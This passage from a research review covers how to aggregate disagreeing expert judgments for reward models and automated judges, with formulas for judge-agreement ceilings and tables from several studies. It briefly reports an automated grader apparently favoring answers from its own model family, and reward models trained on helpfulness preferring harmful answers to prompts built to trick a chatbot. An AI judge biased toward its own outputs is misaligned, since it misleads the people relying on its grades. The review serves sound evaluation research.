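| Medium | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| Short | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

The long answer beats each of the others 3 to 2, but the medium answer has the most votes overall and the highest score. The fitted model gives the medium answer a 58% chance of beating the long one, although only 40% of the experts prefer the medium answer.

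*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a known failure of the Borda count, in which an answer that beats every other one head to head still loses. In this example that might be an advantage, because every expert ranks the medium answer first or second. But the medium answer wins only because the short one, which nobody ranks first, is included. Without it, the long answer would win 3 to 2. The weak answers that developers include in a training set can therefore change which good answer the model prefers.

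Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three supporters of the long answer pretended to prefer the short one to the medium one, the long answer would win, with totals of 6 for long, 5 for short and 4 for medium. Experts who rate answers for an hourly fee probably have little reason to do this, but experts with a stake in the model might.

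A Borda count also doesn't measure how strongly each rater feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The reward model learns to favor answers that leave out the grant, so most users save a few seconds, but a few miss information they badly need. No method that uses only votes can always avoid this, because a vote doesn't show how much is at stake for the voter. Asking raters whether an answer is slightly or much better supplies some of the missing information, but it also gives more influence to raters with extreme views.

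Ordinary inconsistency causes much less trouble than differences in how experts weight criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a model trained on raters' judgments still ranks answers by their average value to the raters if the variation among raters is random and equally large for every answer. Different weights usually violate this condition, because two experts may value a balanced answer equally but disagree sharply about a long one.

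Pooling judgments can also produce a standard that no rater holds. In some of the comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful and honest answer, and in others they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer for 52.4% of these prompts, and the one trained on harmlessness for 3.7%. The model trained on both preferred it for 25.1%, which is probably not what either group of raters wanted.

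The Borda result assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs. Real datasets often contain only two answers per question, in which case a Borda count picks the same winner as a majority vote. The two rules can differ once a model applies what it learned from one question to others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also cites an argument by Dai and Fleisig that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce endless answers and changes as developers collect more data. The Borda result is therefore a better guide to the kind of compromise to expect than to what a particular reward model will prefer.

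### Keeping every verdict

Researchers can keep each expert's verdict and postpone choosing a rule for combining them. This makes sense if disagreements contain information about what experts want, and it takes almost no extra effort. The developers of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally released only combined labels, but they later helped obtain and publish the individual ones so that Zhang and colleagues could study why annotators disagreed.

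However, the votes on a single pair are weak evidence of how a whole field would vote. If the field is evenly divided, a random panel of three experts will still be unanimous 25% of the time. If the field favors one answer 80 to 20, the panel will split 2 to 1 almost half the time. Individual verdicts become informative over many pairs, especially when the same experts judge every pair and judge some of them again.

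Keeping each expert's verdicts also lets researchers report separate results for experts with different priorities. Suppose ten experts compare a system that writes thorough answers with one that writes brief answers. The five who put completeness first prefer the thorough system in 80% of pairs, and the five who put conciseness first prefer it in 20%. Each group has a clear favorite, but the combined result is 50%, the same as if the systems were equally good. With the separate results, a hospital that knows what its staff need can choose the right system.

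Reporting results separately for each group assumes that the groups are real and stable. Results are also less certain for smaller groups: with 100 verdicts per group, a result of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If researchers try many ways of dividing the experts, some will show a difference by chance, so they should define the groups before seeing the results or check the groups on new pairs.

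Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to describe their clinical approach before they start rating, then labeling their scores with it. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but people are often poor at describing how much weight they give to different criteria. Checking each expert's description against their verdicts would be safer.

Jafari and colleagues propose giving more weight to experts whose approach suits the product when its use is known, as with a crisis hotline. They acknowledge that this doesn't work for a general-purpose chatbot, because its next user might be curious about coping strategies or might be in danger. They also recommend more cautious behavior or human review where experts disagree most.

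### When to settle on one label

A chatbot has to send one answer, and a hospital has to buy one system or none, so someone eventually has to apply a rule to the experts' judgments, even when their disagreement is fully recorded. Some experts are also wrong, and errors contributed to some of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined. It makes no sense to preserve a physician's failure to notice an overdose as one perspective among several.

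Length and level of detail contributed to disagreement more often than errors did, though many of those annotators weren't experts. When experts disagree about how much detail a reader needs, combining their judgments into a single label treats one preference as correct and the other as a mistake. A model trained on enough of these labels will serve one group of readers well and another badly, although nobody decided that it should.

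Researchers can address both arguments by recording independent verdicts first and combining them later for a particular purpose. If an expert says they based their verdict on an error in the answer, the others can check that claim without learning how anyone voted, which reduces the pressure to conform. If the experts had imagined different readers, researchers can rewrite the question and ask again. Disagreements that remain after both steps are more likely to be close calls or to concern priorities or standards. Whoever is responsible for the product should then choose the priorities openly instead of leaving the choice to a formula.

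### What an evaluation should publish

Researchers should publish every expert's verdict on every item, with an anonymous code for each expert. Readers can then calculate agreement, try a different rule for combining the verdicts, or look for groups of experts with different priorities. If the experts discussed their verdicts, the data should include the verdicts they held before the discussion. When there are only three experts, a code may not hide who they are, so researchers should get their consent to publish individual verdicts.

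Researchers should also name the rule they used to combine the verdicts into a result, and give the number of items that were unanimous, split, adjudicated or dropped. They should say who adjudicated and whether that person saw the earlier votes. If another reasonable rule would change the winner, they should say so next to the main result. For example, researchers reporting on the three experts who compared A and B would say that A won on overall verdicts and B won on two of three properties.

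Researchers who report an agreement figure should explain how they treated ties and what they asked the experts to judge. Hwang and colleagues also recommend reporting the experts' depth of knowledge and which systems they compared, because both affect agreement. They encourage researchers to describe the disagreements as well as count them.

Jafari and colleagues want every evaluation to report reliability statistics, and cite a review that found most major papers on training models with human feedback don't include them. They also want developers to disclose which expert perspectives shaped a system and to acknowledge that others exist. For the mental health responses, developers could briefly disclose that one of the three psychiatrists gave high marks for boundaries only to responses that stated they came from an AI, while another accepted responses that suggested professional help and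 didn't claim to be therapy.

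## Training and testing automated judges on disputed verdicts

An automated judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other, though researchers often treat the experts' rate of agreement as the highest score a judge could get. A judge that only matches that rate may still weigh the properties of an answer differently from every expert.

### The best score a judge could get

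Lv and colleagues call their experts' 71.4% agreement "a practical upper bound" for models trained on those experts' verdicts. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the same idea in leading journals, university lectures and slides by textbook authors. An earlier review, however, had listed 20 systems that agreed with people better than people agreed with each other.

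Suppose 80% of the experts in a field prefer answer A to answer B. Two experts chosen at random agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). An automated judge that always chooses A agrees with a randomly chosen expert 80% of the time, which is higher because the judge never picks the minority answer.

The general limit assumes two options, no ties, and verdicts from experts drawn at random from the same field. For each pair of answers, let q be the share of experts who prefer the more popular answer, and let d = 2q − 1 be its lead. The lead is 0 when the field splits evenly and 1 when it is unanimous. Two experts agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals (1 + d²) / 2. A judge does best by choosing the more popular answer, and it then matches a new expert with probability q, or (1 + d) / 2. Averaging over all pairs of answers gives:

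agreement between experts, a = (1 + average of d²) / 2

best possible accuracy = (1 + average of d) / 2

By the first line, the average of d² is 2a − 1. Since d lies between 0 and 1, it is never smaller than d², so the average of d is at least 2a − 1 and the best accuracy is at least a. The average of d also can't exceed the square root of the average of d². The best possible accuracy against a new expert therefore lies between

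a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If experts agree with each other on 71.4% of pairs, the ceiling on an automated judge's agreement with an expert is between 71.4% and 82.7%. The ceiling can't be lower than the human agreement rate, and it equals that rate only if experts are unanimous on some pairs (here 42.8%) and evenly split on all the others. It reaches 82.7% if experts split 82.7% to 17.3% on every pair.

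Three verdicts per pair can't narrow this range, because the agreement rate then determines the share of unanimous pairs. Researchers would need at least four verdicts on some pairs to tell whether the disagreement comes from a few evenly split pairs or many mildly disputed ones.

Richie and colleagues' simulations fit the formula. In the simplest one, two simulated annotators had identical tendencies but labeled items with a lot of random noise. Their kappa with each other was only 0.16, while a model trained on 1,000 of their labels reached about 0.35 with them. With evenly split labels, those kappas correspond to 58% and 68% agreement, and the formula gives a limit of 70%. The model could also agree with the annotators more than they agreed with each other when they differed in how readily they said "yes". It did worse than the annotators when they relied heavily on information it didn't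 have, which may be the usual situation for automated judges of expert work.

### Majority labels and individual experts

Many tests compare a judge with the majority of a panel instead of a single expert. A majority is less noisy, so the ceiling on the judge's score can be higher. If experts split 82.7 to 17.3 on every pair of answers, a majority of three picks the more popular answer 92% of the time, so a perfect judge would score 92%. If experts are always either unanimous or evenly split, the ceiling stays at 71.4%.

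*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) compared an automated judge of persuasiveness with ordinary study participants, not experts. Participants agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56.0% of the time, but the judge matched their majority verdict 72.0% of the time. No judge could match a single new participant more than about 67% of the time, so most of the gap between 56% and 72% could arise because a majority verdict is less noisy than one person's. A fairer test left out one participant at a time and compared both the judge and that participant with the others. In 84.1% of comparisons, the judge agreed with the others at least as often as the left-out participant did.

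Majority labels also cast doubt on the accuracy ceiling that Lv and colleagues propose. Their system writes a weighted rubric for each question, and a language model uses it to score two research reports. Training rewarded rubrics that ranked the report most experts preferred above the other. The best version chose the experts' preferred report in 65.7% of test pairs, compared with 59.9% for GPT-5 comparing the reports directly and 48.8% for a general rubric written by people. The test labels were majority votes of at least three experts, so the ceiling lies between 71.4% and 92%.

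Lv and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their conclusion that the remaining errors come largely from ambiguous pairs. The experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs. If the test set had the same share of unanimous pairs and the system guessed on the split pairs, it must have been wrong on about 23% of the unanimous ones. If it did better than guessing on the split pairs, its error rate on the unanimous ones was even higher.

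A judge can also do better when it is told whose verdict it is predicting. Maria and Tom disagree on 24% of pairs, so a judge that isn't told which of them gave each verdict can match at most 88% of their verdicts. If it is told, it could match them all, provided Maria and Tom are perfectly consistent.

Real experts' own consistency limits how predictable their verdicts are. The same formula applies, but *a* is now how often the expert repeats a verdict. If an expert repeats 68% of verdicts, at most 80% of their verdicts can be predicted. In 2021, Hashimoto, Bernstein and their coauthors introduced disagreement deconvolution, a method that uses estimates of annotators' consistency to separate their stable opinions from noise.

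### Where automated judges stand

GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. This score averages agreement on two yes-or-no questions, whether the model's work is at least as good as the human's and whether it is better, so the accuracy formula still applies with half credit for ties. A perfect grader would therefore score between 70.8% and 82%, which means GDPval's grader falls short by 5 to 17 points.

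Patwardhan and colleagues left 12 of the 220 tasks out of this comparison because the grader often couldn't handle them. The grader, which uses GPT-5, also agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's more capable models. The researchers connect this to evidence that models favor their own answers, but the human graders also agreed less on strong models' work.

Results in medicine are more mixed. For *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) collected 9,217 scores that physicians had given to written answers on clinical cases. They then asked language models to score the same answers with the same rubrics. On two tasks, they counted a model and a physician as agreeing if their scores were within one point of each other on a scale from 0 to 5. On the other tasks, the scores had to be within 10% of the maximum score of each other.

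| Task | Best frontier judge | Its agreement with physicians | Physicians' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation notes | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 77% |
| Emergency cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 88% |
| Diagnostic reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 67% |
| Published diagnostic puzzles | GPT-5 | 87% | 92% |
| Treatment decisions | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 95% |

On three tasks, the best automated judge beat the physicians, but which judge was best varied by task. On diagnostic reasoning, Gemini reached 68%, GPT-5 30% and Claude 28%. Much of that gap came from differences in strictness. Gemini gave the answers 74% of the available points on average, as the physicians did, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. Strictness also varied by task, with Claude the harshest of the three on the diagnostic puzzles and the most lenient on the emergency cases. These differences would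 matter less in pairwise comparisons.

The table also favors the judges. Where several physicians had scored an answer, Buckley and colleagues compared the judges with the physicians' reconciled or average score, whereas the last column compares individual physicians with each other. They describe agreement between physicians as an upper bound for judges, although three of their own results exceed it.

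*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this mismatch by holding out each human rater in turn and comparing that person with the median of the others. The study reanalyzed three software benchmarks whose raters included volunteers and computer science students. In one task, raters scored how well descriptions of code changes explained the reason for the change. On the half of the descriptions that divided raters most, GPT-4's alpha with the median rating was 0.63, compared with 0.57 for held-out raters, and the difference was not statistically significant. The raters' alpha with each other was 0.40, and using that as the human baseline would make GPT-4 seem far better than a person.

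Testing a judge on disputed items also makes it look better than it is. The original raters agreed poorly with each other on these items, so almost any outsider compares well with them. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo appeared to beat the raters by a wide margin. But when He and colleagues put one of the human raters in the judge's place, that rater appeared to beat the others by about as much.

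Across all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the held-out raters in all nine comparisons, though the gap was sometimes small. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement. Disputed items don't explain the whole shortfall, because these models reached alphas of only 0.52 to 0.68 on summaries whose content all three people had scored identically.

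### The same agreement with different weights

A judge can match the human agreement rate without sharing any expert's weights. Suppose half the experts in a field have Maria's weights and half have Tom's. Maria and Tom agree on 76% of pairs, so two experts chosen at random agree 88% of the time on average. A judge that weights completeness and conciseness equally is exactly halfway between Maria and Tom, so by the angle formula it agrees with each of them on 88% of pairs, the same as the human rate.

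A judge with Maria's exact weights would agree with half the experts on every pair and with the other half on 76% of pairs, so it would also average 88%. Telling it apart from the compromise judge would require measuring its agreement with each expert separately. Even a judge that always chose the longer answer would have agreed fairly often with the experts studied by Xu and colleagues.

How well an automated judge agrees with people depends as much on the choice of people as on the choice of judge. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's scores for 1,600 news summaries with the scores of two human panels. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. The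 experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the model's did. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts saw each other's scores before a second round, so the cause of the gap is uncertain.

On relevance, the model's correlation with the experts' average was 0.594, almost the same as one expert's correlation with the other two (0.595). Narayanan estimates that a perfect judge could have reached about 0.84. A judge can therefore be as good as a single expert and still miss much of what the experts agree on.

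Automated judges may agree with each other for reasons that experts don't share. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026), 12 models compared replies to hateful messages. When judging which reply made the more coherent argument, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B reached a kappa of 0.76 with each other but only 0.21 and 0.18 with the experts. If the two models had only the experts' labels in common, their kappa with each other would be roughly 0.04, the product of their kappas with the experts.

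The models may have learned the same tendencies from similar training data, or they may have detected real differences that the experts' labels missed. Those labels were crude, because the experts had scored each reply separately and Alali and colleagues then turned the scores into comparisons. About 95% of the coherence scores were 1 or 2 out of 5, so half of the comparisons were ties. The models were also older open-weight ones, and newer models might agree more with the experts.

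Shared errors limit what researchers can gain by adding judges. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), where people compared chatbot answers containing advertising, a vote of eight models matched the human choice of A, B or a tie only about half the time, and one small model trained on human preferences did better. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking alone matched the majority of three experts on 75.3% of comparisons, while a vote of three models matched it on 69.2%. Voting brought no visible benefit, though the difference could be due to chance because there were only 100 comparisons.

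### Reward models and judges on disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can identify pairs of answers that people disagree about. They trained models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested them on 500 new examples from each. One model trained on HelpSteer2's combined labels favored one answer almost as strongly in disputed pairs as in agreed ones, even when annotators had strong preferences on both sides. It scored the two answers in those pairs an average of 1.34 points apart, compared with 1.57 for agreed pairs and 0.86 for pairs that most annotators called ties. Training on every annotator's label instead of the combined ones didn't fix this.

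A single score per answer can't express this kind of disagreement. If two answers have nearly equal scores, people may find them equally good, or half may strongly prefer each one. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models that predict a mean and a variance for each answer's score. A score difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, and a larger one counts as a preference. If the difference has a mean of 0.5 points in A's favor and a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 50% of people prefer A, 48% call a tie and 2% prefer B. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 50% still prefer A, but 19% call a tie and 31% prefer B.

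A second version predicts how likely annotators are to give an answer each score from 1 to 5. It treats an answer as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely.

Zhang and colleagues used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well each model detected disputes. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen disputed pair as more disputed than a randomly chosen agreed one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

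| Model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Mean and variance | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Probability of each score | – | 0.648 | – | 65.9% |

The best distributional model improved AUROC by about 0.16 on each dataset, and predicting a variance did not reduce accuracy. An AUROC of 0.65 means the model would pick out the disputed pair only about two times in three when shown one disputed and one undisputed pair. It can therefore help researchers decide which pairs to inspect, but it can't reliably replace a second human opinion.

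Automated judges were just as decisive. Zhang and colleagues gave one a standard set of instructions and counted how often it named a winner.

| Annotators' verdicts | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly ties | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disputed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Disputed, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would call disputed pairs ties. This is a hard test because their definition of a dispute excludes pairs on which nobody had a strong preference. The answers in a disputed pair may therefore differ more visibly than those in an ordinary pair, which would encourage any judge to pick a winner.

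Whether decisiveness is a fault also depends on the judge's purpose. If 60% of experts prefer A, a judge that always picks A will match a new expert as often as possible, while one that calls a tie will match no expert who has a preference. But a developer who trains a chatbot on the verdict "A" treats a 60–40 split like a unanimous one. Researchers could instead ask the judge what share of experts would prefer A and measure the squared error against each expert's vote. A judge that predicts 60% and one that predicts 100% both favor A, so they have the same accuracy, but their average squared errors would be 0.24 and 0.40.

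### Filtering disputed test questions

Decisive judges can penalize behavior that a developer could reasonably choose. When annotators disagreed about whether complying with a request was better than refusing it, Zhang and colleagues' judge preferred the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On ambiguous requests, its scores averaged 8.48 out of 10 for answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 for answers that asked the user to clarify.

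Zhang and colleagues therefore propose removing divisive questions from benchmarks that use automated judges. They tried this on WildBench, whose questions come from real conversations with chatbots. For each question, they used their second distributional model to estimate how likely each answer from the five top-ranked models was to get a 1 and how likely to get a 5. They multiplied the two probabilities to measure how divisive each answer was, then averaged over the five answers to measure how divisive the question was.

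The researchers then read the 50 most divisive questions, about 5% of the benchmark. In 21, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the compliant answer every time. Another eight questions were ambiguous. In six of those, a model asked for clarification, and that model lost in five of the six. The filter found real problems, but without the same count for randomly chosen questions, it is hard to tell how much better it is than picking questions at random.

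Removing these questions also stops the benchmark from testing how models handle them. He and colleagues suggest a score called Human-Ceiling Agreement, which gives disputed items less weight instead of removing them. It compares the judge with each individual rating. A judge that scores at random gets 0, and one that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other gets 1. For explanations of code changes, the most disputed half of the items carries 17% of the weight. Because the combined score depends little on those items, they recommend also reporting results separately for items with high, partial and low agreement.
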